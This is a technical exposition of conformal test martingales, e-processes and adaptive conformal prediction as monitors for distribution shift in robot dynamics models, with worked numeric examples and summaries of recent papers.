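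On the six ice errors in the table, the Simple Jumper grows from 1 to only 2.1, while the power bet reaches 14.9. No account can gain more than 50% in a step, and the first bet has no effect because the five accounts cancel out. But the Simple Jumper also detects errors that become unusually small, so the user doesn't have to guess the direction of the change beforehand.

### Betting on spread and shape

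Linear bets cannot profit if the p-values move towards both ends at once and keep their average of ½. This happens when the score is the signed error and the errors become more variable in both directions. (With the absolute error as the score, a wider spread simply gives more small p-values.)

*Betting on Moments* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) extends the Simple Jumper with shifted Legendre polynomials, which each average zero on the interval from 0 to 1. The bet becomes 1 + ε*P*(*p*), where *P* is one of the polynomials and ε takes one of five values from −½ to ½. The first polynomial, 2*p* − 1, gives the original Simple Jumper. The second is 6*p*² − 6*p* + 1. With ε = ½, the bet equals 1.5 at either end of the interval and 0.75 in the middle, so capital tends to grow when the p-values are more widely spread. A negative ε favors a narrower spread. The third polynomial is used to bet on skewness,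 and higher ones on more complicated shapes.

A gambler can multiply bets of several degrees, dividing by the average payoff where necessary to keep the product fair. But tracking every combination of five values of ε takes 125 accounts for three degrees and 625 for four, and little of the money goes to the account with the right combination. Hallberg Szabadváry's "variational" version runs a separate jumper for each degree and multiplies the bets that use each jumper's average ε, which takes only 15 accounts for three degrees.

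He compared the methods on 6,497 red and white wines, using each wine's chemistry and quality rating. The first 1,599 wines were the initial reference set, and the gambler bet on the other 4,898. The table gives the base-10 logarithm of final wealth.

| Order of the wines | Degree 1 only | Degree 2 only | Degrees 1–3, all combinations | Degrees 1–3, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −18.4 | −19.1 |
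| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 50.9 | 49.3 |
| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 40.5 | 38.3 |
| Original file order | 56.2 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 88.9 |

An operator who stops at the alarm never sees differences of ten or thirty orders of magnitude. In a second experiment, a model trained on white wines rated red ones. With an alarm threshold of 100, the median delay was 86 wines for degree 1 and 83 for degrees 1 and 2 together. The gap widened only at a threshold of a million, where the median delays were 165 and 141 wines.

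The first row of the table matters more for a robot that drives for hours before anything happens. After the shuffled wine data, every method in the table had less than a millionth of its starting wealth, and gains after a later change would first have to make up that loss. Averaging over five sharing rates, one of which shares out everything and so in effect never bets, keeps wealth from falling below one fifth of its starting value.

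### Why the gambler must not see the errors

Conformal martingales can detect violations of exchangeability, whereas a test supermartingale built from the full record has no power against them. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) proves this lack of power for sequences with two possible outcomes.

A simplified version of the argument uses a wheel that either grips or slips at each step. Under the null, steps are independent and the slip rate is constant, but it can take any value. Suppose that after some history the next bet multiplies wealth by *a* if the wheel slips and by *b* if it grips. The bet must be fair under a slip rate of 0.999, under 0.9999 and so on, which is only possible if *a* is at most 1. Similarly, *b* must be at most 1 because the bet must also be fair under slip rates close to zero, so the gambler's wealth cannot increase at any step, whatever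 the history.

In a conformal test martingale, the gambler sees only the p-values, and the bets have to be fair only given the earlier p-values. They may be very unfair given the raw record. Suppose the slip rate is 50% but the first ten steps are all grips, which happens about one time in a thousand. If a slip scores 1 and a grip scores 0, the next step has a 50% chance of producing the largest of eleven scores and a p-value below 1/11. The expected payoff of the power bet with ε = 0.5 is then 2.16. A gambler who could recognise such moments would make money under the null, but nobody can recognise them from the p-values alone, because a run of tied scores produces uniform p-values, just as other runs do.

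Because of this restriction, the gambler may not choose bets by looking at the size of the errors, the terrain or the camera image. Ville's inequality still limits the chance that wealth ever reaches 20, so the false-alarm guarantee holds whatever the operator looks at. But if the operator decides when to stop by watching the raw errors, the wealth at that moment may not be an e-value. For the same reason, an engineer who runs a conformal monitor beside a PIT monitor should split the false-alarm probability between them instead of averaging their wealth.

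### An e-process for dependence between steps

Ramdas and colleagues also construct an e-process that does use the full record. For the gripping and slipping wheel, it is the probability of the record under a weighted average of all two-state Markov chains, divided by the highest probability that any constant slip rate gives the record. The divisor is at least the probability under the true rate, so the ratio never exceeds the wealth of a gambler who knows the true rate and bets against it. That wealth is a test martingale, so the ratio is an e-process.

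Suppose grips and slips are about equally common and each step repeats the previous outcome about 80% of the time. After 20 steps with 15 repeats, the e-process is about 1.7. After 40 steps with 31 repeats, it is about 42, which is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. Not knowing the transition probabilities lowers the log-wealth by roughly ln *t* after *t* steps.

This e-process can miss patterns that span more than two steps. If the wheel grips twice, slips twice and repeats this forever, the sequence is perfectly predictable, but half of all grips are followed by another grip and half by a slip, so the e-process tends to zero. A version that conditions on the last two outcomes would detect the pattern, with a log-scale penalty of about 2 ln *t*. No test can detect every violation of exchangeability. If only the first step has a different slip rate, all the evidence comes from a single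 observation, however much data follows.

### Contamination of the reference pool

In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call the problem at step 16 of the ice example "test-time contamination". After a change, each new score joins the pool that later scores are ranked against, so the changed behaviour gradually comes to look normal. In their demonstration with a change at step 300, the p-values jumped and then drifted back towards an average of 0.5.

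An early change can severely weaken a conformal test martingale's ability to detect it. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 conformal test martingales on a sharp shift that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Running the martingales on some unshifted data first improved detection, but even then only a small fraction of them detected the shift.

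A short calculation shows how much evidence is available. Suppose the monitor sees *T* clean errors from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, after which the mean moves to μ for good. Once *m* shifted errors have joined the pool, the pool's mean is μ*m*/(*T* + *m*), so a new error stands out from it by only μ*T*/(*T* + *m*). For a small shift, the best growth rate is about half the square of this difference. Adding up over all later steps gives

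(μ²/2) × Σ *T*²/(*T* + *m*)² ≈ μ²*T*/2.

If μ is 0.5 and *T* is 20, the total gain is 2.5. The gambler gains about half of it in the first 20 steps after the change and three quarters in the first 60. An alarm at α = 0.05 requires a log-wealth of ln 20, or 3.0, so the gambler's average log-wealth stays below the alarm threshold however long the robot drives on wet ground.

The same limit follows from a stricter argument that holds however the gambler bets. If the first *T* errors also came from the shifted distribution, all errors would have the same distribution, so the null would be true and expected wealth would be at most 1. The real run differs from this hypothetical run only in its first *T* errors, each of which contributes a Kullback–Leibler divergence of μ²/2. No e-value can have an expected logarithm larger than the total divergence, which is μ²*T*/2.

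This limits the average, and a lucky run can still raise an alarm. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, use the same comparison to limit the probability of an alarm. For any test whose false-alarm limit α holds for every error distribution, that probability is at most

Φ(√*T* |μ| − *z*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is 1.645 for α = 0.05. With 20 clean errors and a shift of 0.5, it is 72%. A 95% chance of detection would take at least 44 clean errors, or 4.4 seconds of driving before the change.

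The gambler who trusted the model's predicted distribution gained 0.125 per step for as long as the same ground stayed wet. Without a trusted distribution, the gambler's total gain is at most 0.125 for each clean error seen before the change. This limit hardly matters for large shifts. If the mean moves by three standard deviations, each clean error raises the limit by 4.5.

### Keeping the reference set fixed

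One obvious remedy, ranking every new score against a fixed reference set of clean scores collected before deployment, makes the ranks dependent and can cause false alarms. With 100 reference scores, the average rank of new scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, typically differs from ½ by about 0.03 because of which scores happened to be collected. This bias is the same at every step, so a gambler who has learned it gains about 0.005 per step and would raise a false alarm after roughly 600 steps, or one minute of driving.

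Shaer and colleagues' conditional conformal test martingale corrects for this. Its null hypothesis is that the new scores are independent draws from the distribution that produced the reference set. Let *p* now be the share of reference scores at or below the new score, so that large errors give values near 1. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, this share is within

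*w* = √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*))

of the true cumulative probability for every possible score at once, where *n* is the size of the reference set. With 1,000 scores and δ = 0.01, *w* is 0.051.

The bet then includes a penalty for this uncertainty. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, write the payoff as

1 + κ(η(*p* − ½) − |η|*w*),

where the gambler chooses η between −1 and 1 from past data, and κ = 1/(½ + *w*) keeps the payoff from going negative. With η = 1 and 1,000 reference scores, a score at the 95th percentile pays 1.72 and a score at the median pays 0.91.

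While nothing has changed, the true cumulative probabilities average ½. If the band is correct, *p* averages at most *w* away from ½, and the penalty cancels any profit from that bias. The gambler's wealth is therefore a test supermartingale for any reference set whose band is correct. Allowing for the chance that the band is wrong, the total probability of a false alarm is at most

α + (1 − α)δ.

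Setting both α and δ to 0.05 would allow 9.75%. An engineer who wants 5% overall can use α = 0.04, which means a threshold of 25, and δ = 0.01.

Some exception for bad reference sets is necessary. Kuang and Xia prove that a test that keeps its false-alarm probability below α for every distribution and practically every reference set has at most an α chance of detecting a real change.

When the reference set is small, the penalty prevents the test from detecting small shifts. A shift of half a standard deviation moves the average of *p* from 0.5 to about 0.64. With 100 reference scores and δ = 0.01, *w* is 0.16, so every bet loses on average even after the change. Bets can gain on average only with at least about 140 reference scores. Shaer and colleagues claim an advantage over standard conformal martingales only for reference sets of reasonable size, such as more than 500 scores.

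### Exact probabilities for the next rank

Kuang and Xia avoid the confidence band by calculating the dependence exactly. A reference set of *n* scores divides the line into *n* + 1 slots. Under the null, the probability that the *t*-th new score falls into a given slot is

(1 + number of earlier new scores in that slot) / (*n* + *t*).

With ten reference scores, the first new error exceeds all of them with probability 1/11. If it does, the second exceeds all ten with probability 2/12, and if that happens too, the third does with probability 3/13. The probability of three such errors in a row is therefore 1/286. A naive test that treats the ranks as independent would use 1/1,331 and overstate the evidence. Bets against the exact probabilities form a test martingale, and the false-alarm limit is α, with no added δ term.

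They compared the methods on photographs with 15 kinds of severe corruption, using a classifier's uncertainty about each image as the score. The table gives the number of corrupted images each method needed to reach an 80% detection rate over 150 trials.

| Clean reference images | Exact rank probabilities | Standard conformal martingale | Conditional conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 176 | not within 5,000 |
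| 30 | 23 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 40 | 94 |

The gap was much smaller with 1,000 reference scores and simulated normal data. With bets on the average rank, the exact method needed 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional martingale in the nine settings that Shaer and colleagues had used. When the distribution only widened or changed shape symmetrically, these bets detected almost no changes in 1,000 steps, while bets on the distance from the median detected nearly all of them.

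Even with a fixed reference set, the evidence from the exact method is still limited. As shifted scores accumulate in the same slots, the formula raises the probability of those slots, and the average signal shrinks in proportion to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *t*). With 1,000 reference scores, the signal takes about 1,000 steps to halve, so a larger reference set slows the decline. The conditional martingale's signal does not fade, but its detection probability has the same kind of ceiling. For a robot, the exact method looks like the better default if clean data are scarce. With either method, wealth lost during a long uneventful run delays a later alarm.

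### Conformal blindness

Exchangeable scores give uniform p-values, but p-values can also be uniform when the data are not exchangeable. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a very large change that no conformal test martingale using a particular score can detect.

Each observation is a pair (*x*, *y*) from a two-dimensional normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of ½. The task is to predict *y* from *x*. The score is the true conditional density of *y* given *x*, which is ideal for narrow prediction intervals. The score depends only on the prediction error *y* − *x*/2. If the means move from (0, 0) to (20, 10), the average prediction error is still 10 − 20/2 = 0 and its spread is unchanged, so the scores have the same distribution as before. The same is true when the means shift anywhere along the line *y* = *x*/2.

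In a simulation with 10,000 observations before the change and 10,000 after it, the two clouds of points did not overlap, yet the p-values stayed uniform and the Simple Jumper's wealth kept falling. When the means moved only to (2, 2), which is off the line, the Simple Jumper's wealth passed 10²⁵⁵.

When monitoring a dynamics model, it is mostly desirable that the test misses this change. If *x* is the commanded speed and *y* the distance travelled, the robot has started to drive faster and the model still predicts its motion correctly. Hallberg Szabadváry makes the same point about prediction intervals, which stayed valid and did not widen. To detect that the robot has left its usual range of speeds, an engineer can use the Mahalanobis distance as the score. It measures how far the pair (*x*, *y*) lies from its usual mean, relative to the usual spread and correlation. The new centre is at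 a distance of 20, whereas a typical observation before the change is at about 1.2.

A poorly chosen score can also hide a change that matters. Suppose a robot ends each step 1.5 cm to the left or right of its predicted position, at random with equal probability, until a damaged wheel makes it end 1.5 cm to the left every time. A 25-step path now ends nearly 40 cm off, but the absolute error at each step is still 1.5 cm, so its p-values remain uniform. Using the signed error as the score would reveal the change quickly.

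In theory, the most powerful score is the likelihood ratio between the distributions after and before the change, but computing it requires knowing the change in advance. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests combining several scores into one. In his example, this restores detection when the Mahalanobis distance is included, but the combined score may miss some other change. Testing each score separately is safer but raises the alarm threshold for each one.

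## When transitions can be treated as exchangeable

A badly chosen score can make a conformal monitor miss a change in the dynamics. It can also cause false alarms, because the successive states of a moving system are usually not exchangeable.

Suppose *x* is a robot's distance, in centimetres, to the left of the path it should follow. At each step the controller removes a tenth of this distance and uneven ground adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm:

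*x*(*t*+1) = 0.9 *x*(*t*) + noise.

If the robot starts 40 cm from the path, it is typically about 36 cm away after one step and 17 cm after eight. In more than nine runs out of ten, the first nine states are in decreasing order. If lower states score higher, each new state in these runs gets the highest score so far. With the power bet (ε = 0.5) and τ = 0.5, the *n*-th state multiplies wealth by √(*n*/2), and wealth passes 20 at the ninth state, after 0.8 seconds.

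The same equation held throughout, so the dynamics never changed. The alarm does not contradict Ville's inequality, which limits the probability of an alarm only when the states are exchangeable. The monitor correctly rejected exchangeability, but the operator wanted to know whether the coefficient was still 0.9.

Waiting for the robot to settle removes the downward trend but not the dependence between states. A settled robot's distance has a standard deviation of 2.3 cm at every step, so all its states have the same distribution. But the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring states and 0.01 between states 44 steps apart, and exchangeability requires it to be the same for every pair. *Conformal testing* (2021) designs conformal martingales to reject exchangeability when a two-valued sequence is a Markov chain, so ordinary dynamics are the alternative hypothesis for such a test.

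Bets against the model's predicted distribution don't require exchangeable transitions because they account for the current state. Engineers who don't trust that distribution can instead score prediction errors, treat whole episodes as single observations, or reweight the reference data.

### Conformal monitors on camera streams

Early monitors for cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines) applied conformal martingales to raw sensor data. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) monitored camera images, taken 20 times a second, from a simulated car with an emergency brake. Their neural networks learned from 8,160 images of drives with little or no rain, and scored how unusual each new image was compared with 2,040 reference images. One version of the monitor computed the martingale from 5 to 20 randomly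 varied reconstructions of each image, while the other used the latest 5 to 20 images.

In 92 drives with heavier rain than in training, the monitors detected every change and took 12 to 21 images on average to raise an alarm, or roughly 0.6 to 1 second. In the other 108 drives, they raised zero to two false alarms, depending on the settings.

Cai and Koutsoukos partly acknowledge that the independence assumption did not hold. They note that consecutive images are correlated, and that wealth accumulated over a whole drive would keep growing even in normal conditions. They therefore used a short window, arguing that its images differ mainly by noise and can be treated as exchangeable. But images of one scene are exchangeable only with one another, and the bets require them to be independent draws from the distribution that produced the reference images.

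Suppose ten nearly identical images show the same unusual road sign, and each has a p-value of 0.05. The power bet with ε = 0.5 multiplies wealth by 2.24 for each image, and so by 3,125 for all ten. If every scene produced ten equal p-values, wealth would grow by at least that factor in 5% of normal scenes. For a valid e-value, that probability is at most 1 in 3,125. Ten reconstructions of one image have the same problem.

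The low number of false alarms therefore came from the thresholds, which Cai and Koutsoukos tuned, apparently on the same 200 drives. For the window of images, the thresholds were between 8 and 17 on the log scale, whereas a test martingale needs a threshold of 3 to limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

Later work did not fully solve the problem. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) relies on the claim that p-values are independent and uniform if the data have the same distribution as the training set, but the settled robot is a counterexample. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) scores short clips instead of single images. It speeds up, shuffles or reverses a clip and measures how badly a network identifies the alteration, so it can detect a skid or a frozen camera even if each image looks normal. But its guarantee covers one clip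 that is independent of the reference clips, not a whole drive of successive clips.

### Scoring the prediction errors

Subtracting the prediction 0.9*x*(*t*) from the next state leaves an error equal to the noise. If the noise is independent and has the same distribution at every step, these errors are exchangeable wherever the robot starts. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this use of the exchangeability test, with a score that measures error relative to a trained model.

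A constant bias leaves the model's errors exchangeable, but a bias that depends on the state can make them dependent. Suppose the learned coefficient is 0.8 instead of 0.9. From 40 cm the model predicts 32 cm and the robot typically ends up at 36 cm, an error of 4 cm. The error shrinks as the robot approaches the path, which produces the same kind of trend as before. Even after the robot settles, successive errors have a correlation of 0.14. The correlation fades so slowly as the errors get further apart in time that the average error over a long stretch has nearly four times the variance it would have if the errors were independent.

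The noise must also have the same distribution throughout. If the noise doubles when the robot drives faster, the errors grow whenever the planner increases the speed. Dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation fixes this only if those predictions are right up to a constant factor. An engineer who trusts the predictions that much could almost bet against the model's predicted distribution directly, and the evidence would not fade after a change. The main advantage of the conformal version is that it doesn't require knowing the shape of the noise distribution.

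### When the model is still learning

In *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026), Han, Li and colleagues tested error scores on real data while a model was learning from the same errors. They used five public data streams, two of oil temperatures in electrical transformers and the others of weather, electricity and road traffic. Three pretrained models forecast the next 96 values of each stream, and a small filter, called the adapter, learned to correct the forecasts. The researchers used a conformal monitor with a threshold of 20 to bet on the adapter's errors.

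The monitor raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs without artificial corruption. The median first alarm came after 460 steps, and individual runs had between 18 and 1,340 alarms. This monitor used a sliding reference window and restarted after each alarm, so it had no formal guarantee in any case. Han and colleagues therefore ran saved scores through a standard conformal martingale, which raised an alarm in all 180 runs. If the scores were exchangeable, we would expect alarms in at most 9 runs. They also raised the threshold to a million on half of these runs, and the martingale still raised an alarm in every one.

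These counts don't prove that the alarms were false, because the real streams may have changed. Simulations with known noise provide stronger evidence. In the table, "overlapping" means that successive 96-step outcomes share 95 of their values, as they do in practice.

| Scores | Runs in which the standard martingale raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Simulated, correct model, independent outcomes | 2–3 of 60 |
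| Simulated, correct model, overlapping outcomes | 58–59 of 60 |
| Simulated, learning adapter, independent outcomes | 1–2 of 60 |
| Simulated, learning adapter, overlapping outcomes | 54–55 of 60 |
| Real streams, learning adapter, one-step errors only | 54 of 90 |
| Real streams, no adapter, 96-step errors | 39–45 of 45 |

Overlap alone caused alarms even when the model was perfectly correct. Han and colleagues prove that overlapping scores *k* steps apart have a correlation of (96 − *k*)/96, so the scores are not exchangeable.

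The one-step errors are the most relevant to a dynamics model, because one-step outcomes don't overlap. They still led to alarms in every run on the weather stream, the traffic stream and one of the oil temperature streams, and in no runs on the other two streams. The last row shows that the alarms didn't require learning either.

But learning alone can cause alarms. In another simulation with unchanging data, the adapter's estimate of the noise level was still converging when monitoring began. The average score climbed from 90 to 96, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 60 runs. When the adapter kept its noise estimate fixed, only one to three runs in 60 had an alarm. The converging estimate has the same effect as the robot returning to its path. A longer warm-up removed the alarms in the simulation, but on the real streams every run still had alarms even with a fixed noise estimate.

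Adaptation can also hide a real change. After an artificial lasting shift, a detector running on the frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, and in none of the matching runs without the shift. The same detector raised no alarms on the adapter's errors, because the adapter had adjusted to the shift. This is a good reason to keep a frozen copy of a dynamics model for monitoring, even if the planner uses an updated one.

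Needless alarms also did damage, because each one made the adapter partly reset. With immediate feedback, predictions diverged in 60 of 450 runs with the reset and in 1 of 450 when Han and colleagues removed it.

### Whole episodes as single observations

When a robot repeats a task, each episode can count as one observation, even if the states within it depend strongly on one another. The episodes' starting points and tasks must be drawn from the same distribution, and what the robot learns in one episode must not affect the next.

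This approach can work even when the model is wrong. Suppose every episode starts 40 cm from the path and lasts 20 steps. The model with a coefficient of 0.8 then has an average error of about 1.8 cm in each episode, with no trend across episodes. But if later episodes start only 10 cm from the path, the average error falls to about 0.4 cm, and the monitor can raise an alarm even though the dynamics haven't changed.

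In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) built a monitor of this type for robots with cameras. They treated each episode as one unit because several unusual images from the same trajectory may provide no more evidence than one. The monitor draws one image from each new episode and pairs it with one from an earlier episode that it has held back from training. A neural network predicts which image is more recent, then continues training with the new image.

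If the episodes are exchangeable, the network is right half the time, no matter how good it is. A correct guess multiplies wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The alarm goes off when wealth reaches 100, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. The quickest possible alarm takes 13 correct guesses in a row. In the long run, wealth grows only if the network is right more than 62% of the time.

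Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. They generated 1,000 taxiing sequences of about 30 images each, trained on morning and afternoon sequences, and then presented evening episodes in time order. They compared the monitor with the conformal martingale from *Retrain or not retrain*, applied to distances between images, and with a version that used features from a pretrained network.

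| Method | Mean episodes to alarm | Missed shifts in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 unshifted trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency prediction | 14.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Conformal, images | 161.2 | 34 | 2 |
| Conformal, network features | 37.4 | 1 | 1 |

In a second simulated test, with a camera knocked out of position, the recency monitor detected all 100 shifts, taking 21.8 episodes on average. Luo and colleagues then tested a physical robot that floats on a granite table and uses a printed target to dock. After 30 clean training episodes, they covered the target with one more white strip after each docking. The monitor raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed to dock at episode 30. Neither conformal method raised an alarm before the failure. However, the physical test was a single sequence of dockings.

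The proof of the 1% limit has a gap. Luo and colleagues show that each guess has a 50% chance of being right, but a test martingale requires that chance to be 50% given all the earlier guesses. This requirement is met if the monitor uses each held-back image only once. If it reuses an image that happens to be unusually bright, that brightness can help the network guess correctly several times.

The alarm needs at least 13 episodes, so it cannot prevent a crash in the current one. Luo and colleagues intend the monitor for gradual changes, or for fleets in which many robots complete episodes at the same time. The monitor detects changes in the images, such as those caused by evening light, which does not affect how an aircraft rolls. To monitor a dynamics model, engineers would have to feed it a summary of each episode's prediction errors instead of the images.

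### Reweighting for a changed policy

A new planner may make a robot visit states and take actions that were rare in the reference data. If the model is less accurate there, its errors grow even though the dynamics have not changed. Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone (here, the states and actions) covariate shift.

Weighted conformal methods correct for such a shift with the density ratio, which is how often an input occurs now divided by how often it occurred in the reference data. Suppose 80% of the reference steps were slow and 20% fast, and the new planner drives fast 60% of the time. Fast steps then get a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and slow steps a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted p-value is

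*p* = (total weight of larger scores + τ × weight of equal scores) / (total weight).

Suppose there are ten reference errors. Eight come from slow steps and are below 1 cm, and two come from fast steps and are 1.4 and 1.6 cm. A new fast step has an error of 1.5 cm. With τ = 0.5, the ordinary p-value is 1.5/11 = 0.14. If each fast step has weight 3 and each slow step has weight 0.5, the weighted p-value is (3 + 1.5)/13 = 0.35, which is higher because the error is normal for a fast step.

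*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds test martingales from these p-values. It runs two monitors, one on the inputs alone and one on the prediction errors. When the input monitor's wealth passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, uses it to estimate the density ratio, and starts reweighting the errors. The diagnosis depends on which alarms go off.

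| Input monitor | Error monitor | Diagnosis for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | The policy or the visited states changed, and the model still fits |
| No alarm | Alarm | The dynamics changed |
| Alarm | Alarm | The inputs changed too much for reweighting to correct |

The last diagnosis is doubtful on a robot because a change in dynamics also changes the states the robot visits. If the coefficient in the path-following example rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the standard deviation of the settled robot's distance from the path grows from 2.3 cm to 3.2 cm. Both monitors may then raise an alarm, and WATCH would attribute the change to the inputs. The input monitor is also an ordinary conformal martingale on states and actions, so a robot returning to its path can trigger an alarm even if its policy hasn't changed.

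Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on data about medical spending, superconductors and bicycle hire. The input shifts were mild and did not reduce the coverage of the prediction intervals below the 90% target. In averages over 200 repetitions, the ordinary conformal martingale raised unnecessary alarms on all three data sets, while the weighted one raised none. On mildly corrupted photographs, reweighting cut unnecessary alarms by about two thirds.

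When the relation between inputs and outputs changed, the weighted martingale took 176, 183 and 121 steps on average to raise an alarm in the tests on superconductor, bicycle-hire and medical-spending data. The ordinary conformal martingale was about equally fast. Podkopaev and Ramdas's sequential test of the interval error rate took 985, 685 and 514 steps at the same false-alarm limit of 1%.

None of these experiments used trajectories. The density ratio corrects for changes in how often each input occurs, but not for dependence between successive inputs. In principle, Prinster and colleagues' general formula also covers dependent data, but it requires the joint probability density of the whole sequence and a sum over every ordering, which means 3.6 million orderings for ten observations. Also, once reweighting starts, WATCH ranks new errors against a fixed reference set. This makes the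 ranks dependent, so the false-alarm theorem does not strictly cover the version they tested.

*Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that the proofs also assume exact weights, and that the reference data must cover every input that can now occur. If the robot never drove fast in the recordings, no finite weight can correct for that. Inputs that are rare in the reference data also give weak evidence, because a new observation's own weight counts in its p-value. In the example, even a fast step with an error of 40 cm would get a p-value anywhere between 0 and 3/13 (about 0.23), depending on τ.

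Engineers can test the weights with new data. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares the weighted reference scores with a sample of new scores. A mismatch means that the weights are wrong or the dynamics have changed, but the comparison can't distinguish between the two. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes a sequential check that the weights balance the inputs before anyone uses them. This check seems more useful for a robot because it can expose bad weights without using the next states.

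### Checking the scores before trusting the monitor

Before deployment, an engineer can replay the monitor on at least 20 separate recordings in which nothing changed, each as long as a real deployment. If the scores are exchangeable and the false-alarm limit is 5%, four or more alarms in 20 runs would occur less than 2% of the time. If more alarms occur than expected, the engineer can shuffle the scores within each recording and run the monitor again. Shuffled scores are exchangeable by construction, so if the alarms disappear, the order of the scores caused them.

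The p-values give a more sensitive check. If they are independent, the correlation between successive p-values should usually lie within 2/√*n* of zero, or 0.1 for 400 steps. The Ljung–Box test combines the correlations at several lags, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the p-values with a uniform distribution. Han and colleagues found that both tests rejected at the 5% level in all 180 of their replay runs. They treat these results as descriptive because dependence within each stream makes the tests' error rates unreliable.

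If the scores do not look exchangeable, thinning them by keeping only every *k*-th one may help. On the real streams, keeping every 96th score reduced the share of replays with an alarm to 3–4%, compared with 63–67% for the same number of consecutive scores. On the weather stream, the share was still 13–19%. For raw states in the path-following example, the correlation takes 44 steps to fall to 0.01, so thinning to that spacing would leave the monitor with one score every 4.4 seconds. Thinning would not remove the trend at the start.

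The monitor does not always raise false alarms when a correlation test rejects. In one of Han and colleagues' simulations, the Ljung–Box test rejected in 58 of 60 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in only two. The test can also miss dependence. When they applied it to raw errors from the weather stream, one extreme value pushed every estimated correlation towards zero, and the test did not reject in runs with more than 100 alarms. Ranks are less vulnerable because a single p-value cannot be extreme.

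A replay without alarms may only mean that the bets were poor. On the same 90 sets of saved scores, the power bet with ε = 0.9 raised an alarm every time, while the bet with ε = 0.1 raised one in only five, close to the 4.5 expected by chance. The second bet lost its wealth too quickly to exploit the dependence in the scores. Engineers should try several bets before they accept that a set of scores is harmless. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the recordings. A robot whose errors look independent on a calm test track may produce long runs of similar errors in gusty wind.

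## Online conformal prediction as a monitor

Online conformal prediction assumes nothing about the distribution or order of the data, so, unlike a conformal martingale, it is not undermined by dependent errors. It draws a set around each predicted next state and keeps adjusting the set's size so that a chosen share of the observed states, say 90%, fall inside. The method reaches 90% even with bad models, so reaching it does not show that the model fits. A valid alarm therefore has to use the sets for something other than checking that share.

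### Prediction sets for the next state

Split conformal prediction builds the prediction set from held-out errors. Suppose engineers run the robot's model on 99 transitions not used in training, and the 90th smallest error is 1.3 cm. The prediction set is then every position within 1.3 cm of the predicted one. If the next error is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, it ranks among the 90 smallest of the 100 with probability 90%. The next state falls outside the set (a miss) exactly when the conformal p-value is below 0.1.

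With 100 held-out errors, using the 90th smallest as the radius gives coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, and using the 91st gives 90.1%. On ice, where the new errors are not exchangeable with the old ones, a prediction region with a radius of 1.3 cm would miss the true value nearly every time.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the size of the set respond to its own misses. Their method keeps a working error level α*ₜ*, which starts at the target α. The radius at step *t* is the (1 − α*ₜ*) quantile of the calibration errors, so a lower working level gives a larger set. After the robot moves, the method updates the level to

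α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*),

where err*ₜ* is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is a step size. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, a hit raises the level by 0.001 and a miss lowers it by 0.009, so nine hits cancel one miss. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every possible state. If it rises above 1, the set is empty.

These two extremes give the method its guarantee. A set that includes everything cannot miss, so the level never falls below −γ. An empty set cannot hit, so the level never rises above 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over *T* steps gives

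average miss rate − α = (α₁ − α*_T*₊₁)/(γ*T*),

and the right-hand side is at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γ*T*) in either direction. For a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this is 0.91/10 = 0.091, so the average miss rate is between 0.9% and 19.1%. After 10,000 steps it is within one percentage point of the target.

The upper limit is much tighter than that. The level starts only 0.1 above zero and each miss lowers it, so the miss rate after 1,000 steps cannot exceed 0.1 + 0.11/10 = 0.111. No sequence of states can produce more than 111 misses, even if the robot spends the whole time on ice.

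### Adjusting the radius directly

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) applies the same update to the radius itself, a method called quantile tracking. With a step size of 0.1 cm, a miss widens the radius by 0.09 cm and a hit narrows it by 0.01 cm. If errors never exceed 5 cm, the miss rate over the first 1,000 steps is within 5.1/100 = 0.051 of the target. The user doesn't need to know the 5 cm limit to use the method, and a run of misses never produces an infinite set.

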